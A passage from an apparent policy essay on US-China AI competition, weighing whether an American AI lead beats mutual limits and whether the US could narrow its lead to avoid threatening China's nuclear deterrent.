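The middle case is the most favourable to a leader that limits itself, but it may not last. If progress is slow enough for institutions to develop, it may also be slow enough for China to catch up, as Katzke and Futerman expect. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that fade from those that reinforce themselves. By Ikenberry's reasoning, a leader has little reason to bind itself unless its lead is the kind that fades.

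Even in the middle case, supporters of an American lead would have to show that it was better than limits on both countries. They could if China would probably cheat on such limits, if inspectors could not detect the cheating, and if a Chinese government with equal power would be much worse than an American government with too much power. Someone should prefer mutual limits if they think that China would keep a verifiable agreement, that losing control of AI is the greatest danger, or that the United States would abuse its lead.

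A leader could try to reduce the conflict between leading and reassuring by limiting the areas in which it seeks a lead. The United States might keep its advantage in medicine, industry and software without threatening China's ability to retaliate. It would give up AI projects designed to find missile submarines, and limit its missile defences. This would fit the Chinese idea of stability between unequal powers much better than a general promise of good intentions would. It would be hard to carry out, because a general-purpose model that analyses ocean data for shipping companies might also help to find submarines. Trump's plan for a national missile shield would expand missile defences, and a Chinese planner would probably give it more weight than anything Washington promised about AI.
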